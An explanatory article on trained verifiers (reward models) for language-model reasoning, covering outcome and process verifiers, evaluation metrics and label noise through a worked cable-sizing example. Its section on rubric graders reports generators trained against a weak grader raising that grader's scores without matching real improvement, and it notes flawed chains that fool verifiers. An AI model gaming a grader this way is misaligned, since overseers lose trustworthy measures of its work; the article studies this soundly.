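# Trained verifier models for reasoning: outcome, process and generative verifiers

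## What a trained verifier does and how its quality is measured

A trained verifier is a machine-learning model that learns to judge whether another model's reasoning is sound. Large language models answer hard questions by writing out intermediate steps, and fluent text can make mistakes in those steps hard to spot. A verifier takes the question and the steps and returns a judgment, usually a number between 0 and 1. Researchers often call verifiers reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work on mathematical problems in the early 2020s. Developers now use verifiers to pick the best of several answers, to filter training data, and to supply the score in reinforcement learning, where a model shifts towards outputs that score well.

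The generator is the model that writes the answer. The steps it writes, through the final answer, form a reasoning chain (many papers call this a "chain of thought", or CoT). Generators sample their words partly at random, so two attempts at the same question usually give different chains and sometimes different answers.

### An example: sizing a cable

A cable must run 30 m to a load that draws 16 A at 230 V. The task is to choose between a 2.5 mm² and a 4 mm² cable, using the thinner one if it keeps the voltage drop within 3%, which is 6.9 V. Their conductors have resistances of 7.41 and 4.61 ohm per kilometre, respectively. Current flows out through one conductor and back through another, so the total conductor length is 60 m. A generator might write the following three chains.

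| Step | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drop per km at 2.5 mm² | 16 × 7.41 = 118.6 V | 118.6 V | 118.6 V |
| 2. Conductor length | 60 m | 30 m (flawed) | 30 m (flawed) |
| 3. Voltage drop | 7.1 V, 3.1% | 3.6 V, 1.5% (flawed) | 3.6 V, 1.5% (flawed) |
| 4. Comparison with the limit | Over 3%, too thin | Under 3%, acceptable (flawed) | Over a limit misread as 1%, too thin (flawed) |
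| 5. Choice | 4 mm², drop 1.9% | 2.5 mm² (flawed) | 4 mm², drop 0.96% (flawed) |

The right answer is 4 mm². Chain A reaches it by sound reasoning. Chain B omits the return conductor and selects a cable that is too thin. Chain C makes the same mistake but also uses a misread limit, which happens to cancel the error.

Two kinds of label describe these chains. An outcome label records only whether the final answer matches the known one, so A and C are both "correct" and B is "wrong". A step label records whether a single step is correct, which distinguishes A from C. Step labels need a convention for steps that follow a mistake. Step 3 of chain B, for example, is correct arithmetic on a wrong length. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) marks every step that derives from an earlier mistake as incorrect, and the table does the same. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024)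 describes the status of such steps as debatable, and its experts mark only the first error.

Chains like C are common on hard problems. *ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written by open models from 2024. Among solutions with the right final answer, experts found a flawed step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. These shares may well differ for current models.

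### Choosing among several chains

The most common test of a verifier is best-of-N. The generator samples N chains for one question, the verifier gives each chain x a score f(x), and the system returns the answer of the chain with the highest score. The usual baseline is majority vote, which needs no verifier: the system returns the answer that the most chains reach. Verifier-weighted voting combines the two. Each answer a receives the total

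V(a) = sum of f(x) over all chains x that end in a

and the system returns the answer with the largest total. Majority vote is the special case in which every chain scores 1.

Suppose the generator writes five chains for the cable question: one like A, one like C and three like B. Majority vote returns 2.5 mm², by three votes to two. Suppose a verifier then scores A at 0.9, C at 0.5 and the three B chains at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Best-of-N returns chain A, and weighted voting returns 4 mm², by 1.4 to 0.7. If the verifier mistakenly scored the first B chain at 0.95 instead of 0.3, best-of-N would return the wrong answer, 2.5 mm². Weighted voting would still return 4 mm², but only by 1.4 to 1.35.

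How much a verifier adds therefore depends on the mix of correct and incorrect chains. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) finds that a verifier helps on questions where right answers are a minority of the samples; where they are the majority, voting is already nearly perfect. With only two samples, a majority vote cannot break a tie, and *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports 72.7% for weighted voting against 70.0% for majority vote in this case on the MATH500 problem set. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that weighted voting beat majority vote in all six medical settings they tested, by about a point at most, while best-of-N, which trusts the single top score, lost to majority vote in five.

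### Two choices, four designs

Liu and colleagues classify verifiers by two independent distinctions, whether they judge the whole chain or each step, and whether they output a score directly or write a critique first. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares all four combinations and uses the abbreviations in the table.

| | Direct score (discriminative) | Critique, then verdict (generative) |
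|---|---|---|
| Whole chain (outcome verifier) | dORM | gORM |
| Each step (process verifier) | dPRM | gPRM |

Given chain B, a discriminative outcome verifier reads the question and all five steps and outputs one number, say 0.2. The name "outcome" refers to the labels it learns from. Lee and colleagues stress that the verifier can use the intermediate steps in its input to predict whether the answer is right.

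A discriminative process verifier gives each step a numerical score based on the question and the chain up to that point. For chain B, the scores might be 0.97, 0.10, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. To rank whole chains, the system must combine the step scores into one. Lee and colleagues take the minimum, here 0.10. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) multiplies them, but this gives long chains low scores even when every step looks fine. For example, ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60. The choice seems to matter little in practice. Lee and colleagues also tried the product, the average and the last step's score, and found marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead.

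A generative outcome verifier writes a critique of chain B, for instance that the current must return through a second conductor, and closes with "Yes" or "No" on whether the answer is correct. The system then turns that last word into a number by comparing the probabilities the verifier assigns to the two words:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Sampled critiques of the same chain vary, so Lee and colleagues average the score over 10 or 16 critiques.

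A generative process verifier works through the steps in order and writes a verdict on each. In the version that Lee and colleagues test, it stops at the first step it judges wrong, which should be step 2 in chain B. It then writes "Yes" or "No" for the whole solution, which gives the score in the same way. Writing the verdicts takes far more computation than producing a direct score, but it gives the reader a reason they can check. A score of 0.10 at step 2 only shows where the suspected error is, and a score of 0.2 for the whole chain doesn't show where to look.

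### Exact checkers, answer matchers and prompted judges

Researchers also use the word "verifier" for three other kinds of tool: exact checkers, answer matchers and prompted judges. An exact checker applies a fixed procedure. For example, unit tests run a program on chosen inputs, and the proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. The verdict is reliable for whatever the specification covers, but somebody has to write the specification, and for most technical advice nobody has. The executable checks in *VerifierBench* (2026), which return PASS or FAIL, are also exact checkers. An answer matcher compares the final answer with a reference answer; *VerifyBench* (2025) tests such systems. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) points out that simple matching rules can miss that "2 hours"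 and "120 minutes" are the same answer. Even a perfect matcher would pass chain C. A prompted judge is a general language model that is instructed to assess a chain but has not been trained for that task. Liu and colleagues count prompted judges as generative verifiers, but separating them from trained verifiers matters when assessing whether training helps. V and colleagues describe prompted judges as often weaker than fine-tuned ones, whereas in *ProcessBench* the best prompted judges beat the trained process verifiers of 2024. A trained verifier needs known answers or labelled steps during training, but can then judge chains for new questions that have no reference answer.

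### Measuring error detection

Best-of-N measures whether a verifier helps to select answers. Other measures test directly whether it finds errors, and they are easiest to follow on one set of counts. Suppose a process verifier has judged 100 chains of five steps each. Sixty chains are sound throughout. The other forty go wrong at step 2, as chain B does, so each has one sound step and four flawed ones. That makes 340 sound steps and 160 flawed steps. The verifier rejects a chain if it flags any step in it, with these results:

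- In 54 sound chains it flags nothing, and in 6 it wrongly flags one step.
- In 20 flawed chains it flags all four flawed steps.
- In 4 flawed chains it misses step 2 but flags steps 3 to 5.
- In 16 flawed chains it flags nothing.

**Error recall** is the share of real errors that the verifier flags:

error recall = flagged errors / all errors

Counted by chain this is 24/40, or 60%. Counted by step it is 92/160, or 57.5%.

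**False alarm rate** is the share of sound items that the verifier wrongly flags:

false alarm rate = flagged sound items / all sound items

That is 6/60, or 10%, by chain and 6/340, or 1.8%, by step. Error recall needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate, since a verifier that flags everything has perfect error recall. In papers, "positive" usually means "correct", so *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) lists error recall as the "true negative rate", and a "false positive" is a flawed step or chain that the verifier accepts, the opposite of a false alarm.

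The two kinds of mistake have different consequences for best-of-N. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove this for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Let p be the share of sound chains among the generator's samples and α the share of flawed chains that the verifier accepts, which is 1 minus error recall. If the verifier accepts every sound chain, then as N grows the probability of selecting a sound one approaches

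p / (p + (1 − p)α)

The formula is the share of sound chains among the accepted ones. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.4, as in the example, the ceiling is 78.9%, and further sampling does not raise it. If α is 0 and the verifier rejects some sound chains, the probability still approaches 1, but the system needs more samples. The theorem does not exactly fit verifiers with graded scores, because the result then depends on which chains score highest.

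**Ordinary F1** combines precision and recall on whole-chain verdicts. Precision is the share of the verifier's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. Their harmonic mean is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts true positives, FP false positives and FN false negatives. With "sound" as the positive class, the counts are 54, 16 and 6, and F1 is 83.1%. With "flawed" as the positive class they are 24, 6 and 16, and the same verdicts give 68.6%.

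**First-error F1** is the measure in *ProcessBench*. A flawed chain counts as a success only if the verifier names the earliest flawed step, and a sound chain only if the verifier flags nothing. The score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

first-error F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed × accuracy on sound) / (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on sound)

Here the accuracies are 20/40 and 54/60, and their harmonic mean is 64.3%. The four chains with a first flag at step 3 count as failures. Zheng and colleagues call this figure "F1" in *ProcessBench*, although it doesn't use precision. Pandit and colleagues rename it "balanced F1" to avoid confusion, and also apply the formula to single steps and to whole-chain verdicts, on which the example verifier scores 72.0%.

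**PRMScore** comes from *PRMBench* and works on steps. It averages an F1 with flawed steps as the positive class and an F1 with sound steps as the positive class. Song and colleagues write it with two adjustable weights; *MedPRMBench* sets both to one half:

PRMScore = ½ F1(flawed steps) + ½ F1(sound steps)

The two parts are 71.3% and 90.0% in the example, for a PRMScore of 80.7%.

### Why the figures are not comparable

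The table puts the example verifier beside a useless one that accepts every chain and every step.

| Measure | Example verifier | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Error recall, by chain | 60.0% | 0% |
| False alarm rate, by chain | 10.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary F1, sound chains positive | 83.1% | 75.0% |
| First-error F1 | 64.3% | 0% |
| PRMScore | 80.7% | 40.5% |

One verifier, on one set of chains, scores between 64 and 83 depending on the metric. A first-error F1 of 64 on one benchmark may therefore reflect better error detection than a PRMScore of 75 on another. The metrics also differ in the score they give a verifier that detects nothing. The useless verifier, which accepts every step, gets 75.0% on ordinary F1 and 0 on first-error F1. *MedPRMBench* reports a real verifier that accepted every step and still received a PRMScore of 38.5. On *VerifierBench*, any constant verdict scores 0,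 as would a coin flip, whereas Pandit and colleagues put random guessing at 50.

Ordinary F1 also depends on the proportion of sound chains. If 90 of the 100 chains were sound and the verifier kept the same error recall and false alarm rate, its F1 would rise from 83.1% to 92.6%. Results are also harder to compare when evaluations use different thresholds to turn a score into a verdict, or label steps after the first error differently. Even on the same benchmark, verifiers with nearly equal scores can behave differently. In *MedPRMBench*, two verifiers with PRMScores of 86.4 and 86.6 caught 83.0% and 75.7% of flawed steps, respectively, but the first raised false alarms on three times as many sound chains as the second.

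Skill at selecting answers also doesn't imply skill at finding errors. Song and colleagues ranked seven process verifiers by PRMScore and by best-of-8 accuracy and found almost no relation between the rankings (a rank correlation of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). This is weak evidence that the two skills are unrelated, because the study compared only seven verifiers and their best-of-8 results all lay within about two and a half points, but it is still a good reason not to infer one from the other. Liu and colleagues would like evaluations to rely more on best-of-N, because it is closer to how developers use verifiers. That makes sense for a system that samples many chains and needs one right answer. For someone with a single chain of technical advice, error recall and the false alarm rate are more informative, because a verifier could have an excellent best-of-N result and still accept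 chain C.

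## Outcome verifiers: learning from whether the final answer is right

Outcome labels are the easiest labels to produce for training a verifier, because a program can compare final answers with a key and nobody has to read the reasoning. Liu and colleagues trace outcome verifiers to two papers on grade-school mathematics, from 2021 and 2022. Both papers already noted the method's main weakness, which is that flawed reasoning can end in the right answer.

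### From an answer key to a verifier

Training takes three steps:

1. The generator samples many chains, often about 100, for each question in a set with known answers.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each chain and compares it with the key. The outcome label y is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. The verifier, usually a language model with an added output for the score, learns to predict y from the question and the chain.

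The usual loss for the third step is binary cross-entropy. If r is the verifier's score for a chain, between 0 and 1, the loss on that chain is

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

and training adjusts the verifier to lower the average over all chains. Suppose the verifier gives both chain B and chain C from the cable example a score of 0.2. Chain B has the wrong answer, so y is 0 and the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. Chain C has the right answer, so y is 1 and the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. Training therefore pushes the score of chain C up, although its reasoning is as bad as that of chain B.

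Because of the loss, a well-trained outcome verifier's score estimates the probability that an answer matches the key. If 70% of the chains in a group end in the right answer and the verifier cannot distinguish them, it minimises the loss by scoring each one 0.7. The probability of a match equals the probability of sound reasoning only if every sound chain, and no unsound chain, reaches the right answer.

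### The first outcome verifiers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. To make generators, they fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on written solutions. They stopped after two passes over the problems because the generator's samples became too alike after that. They then sampled 100 chains per training problem from each generator and trained a separate verifier, normally of the same size, on the labelled chains. Their default loss was the squared difference between score and label, and using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference. At test time they used best-of-N with 100 chains per problem.

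With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. With small training sets the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorised right answers before it learned anything general about correct reasoning.

They also compared a verifier that gave one score at the end of the chain with one that gave a score after every token (a word or part of a word). Both used the chain's final outcome as the label. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but ended up better, while the end-only verifier soon overfitted. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought the end-only verifier to a similar level. Token scores predict how the chain will end, not whether each step is correct,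 so step 1 of chain B is labeled 0 even though it is correct.

A large generator paired with a small verifier did much better than a small generator paired with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues take this as a hint that the verifier often relies on fairly coarse heuristics to separate one generator's good chains from its bad ones. This is a reason for caution with technical advice, because such heuristics may not involve checking any calculations.

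### Why selection got worse beyond 400 chains

Accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter verifier rose as the number of chains sampled per problem increased to about 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the drop to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Every verifier gives a few flawed chains very high scores. Suppose that one chain in 1,000 is wrong but outscores every right one. Best-of-N will select such a chain whenever one is sampled, and the chance of sampling at least one is 10% with 100 samples, 33% with 400 and 96% with 3,200.

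In reality the best right chain also scores higher as N grows, so the outcome depends on which maximum grows faster. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out. Assume that the scores of right and wrong chains follow bell curves with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. The highest of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above its mean. Setting the two maxima equal gives the point at which the best wrong chain catches up:

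N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

This applies when right chains score higher on average but wrong chains' scores vary more. Accuracy then rises at first, but later falls toward zero as N grows. If right and wrong chains have mean scores of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3, N* is about 260. Lowering the wrong chains' standard deviation to 1.2 raises N* to about 270,000. This sensitivity makes it hard to know a safe N in advance. The result is also worse than the ceiling for verifiers that only accept or reject, where extra samples neither help nor hurt.

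Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Right answers had a higher mean score, but wrong answers often had a larger variance, a pattern that leads to a decline. These were general-purpose reward models, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it caused the decline in 2021. Cobbe and colleagues found a partial remedy in letting several top-ranked chains vote on the answer, which reduces the influence of a single flawed chain with an unusually high score. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 chains and about 30 with 3,200.

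### Final-answer error and reasoning error

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured final-answer error and reasoning error separately for a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found at least one wrong step in the reasoning.

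They trained some generators to imitate full human solutions. Others started from five worked examples in the prompt and then learned from their own chains that reached the right answer. The outcome verifier learned from 96 chains per problem, and a process verifier learned from human step labels on 1,560 chains. At test time the system sampled 96 chains and chose an answer by majority vote or verifier-weighted voting. It then returned one chain with that answer, picking at random after a majority vote and taking the highest-scoring chain when it used a verifier.

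| Generator learned from | Selection | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The first generator had a final-answer error of 41.1% when it wrote a single chain, so most of the improvement came from sampling and voting, and the outcome verifier added another 7.5 points. More surprisingly, the outcome verifier also cut reasoning error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Every chain in the reasoning-error column has a right answer, so the verifier must have learned something about the steps. The second generator shows the drawback of learning from final answers alone, since it nearly matched the first on answers but made far more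 reasoning errors. When Uesato and colleagues trained it on the chains that the outcome verifier scored highest, instead of on all chains with right answers, its reasoning error with the same verifier fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

The reasoning figures are rough because they come from only 200 problems per model, and annotators often disagreed about subtle flaws. The 4.4% could be as low as 0.6% if both annotators must object, or as high as 8.3% if only one must, so the gap between the two verifiers means little.

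Uesato and colleagues also compared the outcome verifier's predictions after each step with both kinds of label. The predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with the verifier's own outcome labels only 77% of the time. Part of this gap is to be expected, since nobody can tell after one correct step how a chain will end. But the order was the same at the last step, where the two labels differ only for flawed chains with right answers. The authors suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They also warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. (The comparison of all four designs, further on, includes a more direct test of whether outcome verifiers use the steps.)

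### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Chains B and C both omit the return conductor but get opposite outcome labels. The verifier learns from chain B that a conductor length of 30 m predicts failure, and from chain C that it predicts success. If the verifier is meant to detect unsound reasoning, chain C has the wrong label (label noise).

Real reasoning chains can also reach the right answer despite a mistake. In one problem from Uesato and colleagues, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet it travels. The generator wrote this rate as 0.2 litres per second instead of per foot, then multiplied it by 80 feet and got the correct answer of 16 litres. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that chose the right option in a physics question after mistaking two repelling magnets for attracting ones.

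Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified such flaws in a small model's output. The largest group, 34 of 131, ignored a precondition, for example by dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like chain C. In 21 cases the chain jumped to the correct result without deriving it, which the authors call a miracle step. They then had the model answer without reasoning. The right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for those with other flawed solutions. This suggests that the model partly recalled answers from its training data, though the authors don't claim to have proved it. It also means that open-ended questions don't remove the problem.

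Flawed chains can make up a large share of the positives. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had three mathematics PhDs re-grade chains whose answers matched the key. The experts rejected 28% of the chains for problems where the generator needed two attempts to produce both a match and a failure, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. The sample leaves out problems that the generator always gets right, so the overall share is probably lower. Sound chains become scarce on harder problems, but chains that reach the right answer by luck don't necessarily become scarce too.

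Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning, but less often. Mang and colleagues deliberately chose 32 difficult questions on which every right answer from their small model had flawed reasoning. Experts then checked the right answers that two 2025 models gave to these questions, and found flawed reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

Correct answers can also be labeled incorrect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites an analysis of one mathematics dataset that found more than 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based matcher were correct. A better matcher can fix many of these errors, but it can't correct the label of chain C.

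It is less clear how much this noise harms a verifier. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a verifier to find wrong steps using only outcome labels. Its error detection on *ProcessBench* tended to get worse as more of the correct training chains were replaced with flawed ones labelled "correct", but the paper describes the method as robust at the noise levels tested.

### How the number of options changes the labels

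Multiple-choice questions add another source of noise, because a chain can hit the right option by chance. Suppose that a share s of all chains is sound, that sound chains always reach the right option, and that unsound chains pick at random among k options. Then the unsound share of the positives is

((1 − s)/k) / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Rao and colleagues use the same expression with a general false-positive rate in place of 1/k. With 1/k, the expression simplifies to 1/(k + 1) if half of all chains are sound. For example, with two options, 100 chains give 50 sound positives and 25 unsound ones that reach the right answer by luck, so a third of the positives are unsound.

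| Options | 80% of chains sound | 50% sound | 20% sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| Four | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| Two | 11% | 33% | 67% |

Models that guess don't choose evenly among the options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that models can eliminate obviously wrong options, so a question with ten options, six of them absurd, is as easy to guess as one with four. A common mistake can instead make a correct answer less likely if it usually leads to the same wrong option, as omitting the return conductor does in the cable question. The developers of the language models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 avoided guessing among options by discarding multiple-choice questions or rewriting them as open-ended ones. The medical model *Gazal-R1* (2025) learned only from multiple-choice questions in its reinforcement-learning stage, and its developers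 report cases where it chose the right option after illogical or false reasoning.

Random luck would do limited damage. A verifier that could tell sound chains from unsound ones would minimise its loss by scoring the sound ones 1 and the unsound ones 1/k, where k is the number of answer choices. This would narrow the gap between them but keep the ranking intact. Systematic luck does more damage. If the thicker cable is the right choice in most training questions, chains that skip the calculation and choose it "to be safe" will usually match the answer key, and the verifier will learn to score them highly.

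### Advice that ends in yes or no, and advice without a key

Many technical questions have two possible answers, such as whether a cable is adequate or a beam will hold. These are the worst case in the table, because even a verifier that has learned its task perfectly gives a score of 0.5 to unsound reasoning that it should reject. A high score for a bare "yes" is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound.

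A simple improvement is to add the quantity that determines the verdict to the answer key. If the cable question asks for the voltage drop at 2.5 mm² as well as the choice, the key contains 7.1 V, and chain C fails because it gives 3.6 V. This catches only errors that change the number, but far fewer unsound chains will reach the right number by luck than the right yes or no.

Sometimes only one of a verifier's two verdicts, "correct" or "incorrect", can be checked. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models that judge whether a program is correct. Tests can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none, so a reward based on tests also rewards the model for answering "correct" whenever the tests miss a bug. An outcome label for "this installation is safe" has the same defect if it only records that nobody has found a fault so far.

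Much advice has no answer key. A plan for wiring a workshop, for example, has no single final answer to match. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes a similar problem with long-form proofs, which cannot readily be rewarded by matching. Without a key, the second training step has nothing to compare, so developers cannot train an outcome verifier on such advice. They can train one on questions that have keys and apply it to the plan, but then they rely on the verifier working on a different kind of task.

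Another option is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader model checks one by one. The grader replaces the answer key, but it can also make mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two graders on medical and scientific questions. The weaker grader agreed with a reference panel of models on 76–82% of judgments, and the stronger on 92%. When generators were trained against the weaker grader, the scores it gave them rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With the stronger grader, the two scores rose together. Even so, the panel rejected some of the criteria that the stronger grader newly marked as met during training, 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

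## Process verifiers: learning to score each step

Chains B and C from the cable example get opposite outcome labels, but in both chains step 1 is labeled correct and step 2 is labeled wrong. A process verifier learns from these step labels, so a later mistake that happens to cancel the first one doesn't mislead it. Step labels are hard to get because an answer key lists only final answers. Researchers have obtained them from people, sampled continuations, other language models and fixed rules.

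### How a process verifier learns

Developers first cut the chain into steps, usually at line breaks, and the verifier gives a score at the end of each step. In *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework for reasoning models, a marker follows every step, and the verifier learns to predict "+" or "-" right after the marker. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues instead replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. Language models read from left to right, so one pass over the chain produces all the scores.

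Let the label y_t be 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and let r_t be the verifier's score. The usual loss is the cross-entropy from outcome training, applied to each step:

loss = −Σ [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)], for t = 1 to m

Here m is the first wrong step, or the last step if the chain has no error. For chains B and C, m is 2. If the verifier scores their first two steps 0.97 and 0.80, the loss for each chain is 0.03 + 1.61 = 1.64. Nearly all of the loss comes from step 2, and training lowers that step's score in both chains.

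In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) stopped labelling at the first wrong step for two reasons. This simplifies the comparison with outcome verifiers, because the only extra information is the location of the first mistake. It also limits the labelling work, because without a known answer, anyone checking whether a chain is sound has to look for its first mistake anyway.

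Under this convention, the scores after the first mistake have no clear meaning. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a verifier that outputs YES if the newest step follows from the question and the earlier steps, assuming that those are correct. If an earlier step is wrong, the definition allows any output. A chain passes if every step gets a YES, and otherwise the first NO marks the error. Readers of a process verifier's scores for chain B should therefore look at the first low score and give little weight to the scores after it. Verifiers trained this way are also at a disadvantage on benchmarks such as *Hard2Verify*, which count later steps that build on a mistake as errors.

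### Human labels and PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had people mark the steps of chains written by a version of GPT-4. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 chains for 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. Labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for ambiguous cases such as a step that is valid but a poor suggestion. They saw the right final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. Before starting, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

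A verifier learns little from chains with obvious mistakes. The team therefore ranked chains with their best verifier so far and mostly showed labellers high-scoring chains with wrong answers, since the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, a similar selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing chains at random. One drawback is that only 14% of the labelled chains end in a correct solution, so the dataset probably contains few chains like C.

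They then compared verifiers by best-of-N on 500 MATH problems kept out of training. With 1,860 chains per problem, the process verifier selected a right answer for 78.2% of the problems. It beat both the outcome verifier and majority vote at every N, and its lead grew with N. The outcome verifier was only slightly better than majority vote. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome verifier got slightly worse as N grew, like the one that Cobbe and colleagues tested in 2021, but the process verifier didn't. On 234 problems from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 chains per problem, the process verifier scored 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%.

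The two verifiers had learned from different chains, so these results don't isolate the effect of the labels. In a second experiment, Lightman and colleagues used their large process verifier in place of the human labellers and trained small verifiers on identical chains with three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large verifier, up to the first mistake
- one label per chain from the large verifier, "correct" only if it accepted every step
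- ordinary outcome labels from the answer key.

Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. The large verifier's whole-chain labels also beat labels from the answer key, and Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the answer key rewarding chains that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. So a verifier improves when its training labels stop rewarding chains like C, and improves further when they show where the mistake is.

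Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final-answer error between outcome and process verifiers. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains this, because in their own experiment a small set of step labels did about as well as a large set of outcome labels. Both of their experiments scored only final answers, so they show that the process verifier selects better but don't measure how many flawed chains it accepts. It missed an error, for example, in a problem where Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag and Bob then moves one back. The chain counted five ways to end with the original colours, but there are ten, because Bob can return either of two balls of the same colour.

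### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with sampling. For each step of a chain, a model called the completer writes K continuations from that point, known as rollouts, and a program compares their final answers with the key. If a_j is the answer of continuation j and a* is the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

soft label = (number of continuations with a_j = a*) / K

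hard label = 1 if at least one a_j = a*, otherwise 0

With K = 8 and a 7-billion-parameter completer, *Math-Shepherd* labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The method needs no human labellers, but it takes a lot of computation, since a five-step chain requires 40 continuations. It also needs an answer key, so it can't label advice that doesn't have one.

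The table applies the method to the cable question, with invented but plausible counts. Chains B and C are identical up to step 3.

| Partial chain | Newest step correct? | Continuations that choose 4 mm² | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B or C, to step 2 | No | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| B or C, to step 3 | No | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| B, to step 4 | No | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
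| C, to step 4 | No | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

One continuation misreads the limit, as chain C does, so the hard label for step 2 is "correct". Chain B gets its first 0 at step 4, two steps late. Chain C never gets a 0, and its soft label rises from 0.125 to 1 at the step that adds a second mistake.

If each continuation has a chance q of reaching the right answer, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)^8. A flawed step from which 10% of continuations recover is labeled "correct" 57% of the time. If the continuations guess at random between two options, this rises to 99.6%, so rollouts are a particularly poor source of labels for yes-or-no advice. The opposite error occurs on hard problems, where a sound step from which only 5% of continuations succeed is labeled "wrong" 66% of the time. Sampling more continuations reduces this error but makes flawed steps more likely to pass. Requiring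 more successes has the reverse effect. Zhang and colleagues found that results got steadily worse as they required more successes, so they recommend requiring only one.

### Correct steps and promising steps

These errors arise because rollouts measure a chain's chance of success, not whether its newest step is correct. Zhang and colleagues describe correctness as a fixed property of the step and the chance of success as a forecast. The forecast also depends on which model continues the chain. Step 2 of chain C is wrong whichever model continues it, but a strong model might correct for the missing conductor and still reach the right answer seven times out of eight. A step that only restates the question is correct but doesn't bring the chain closer to the answer.

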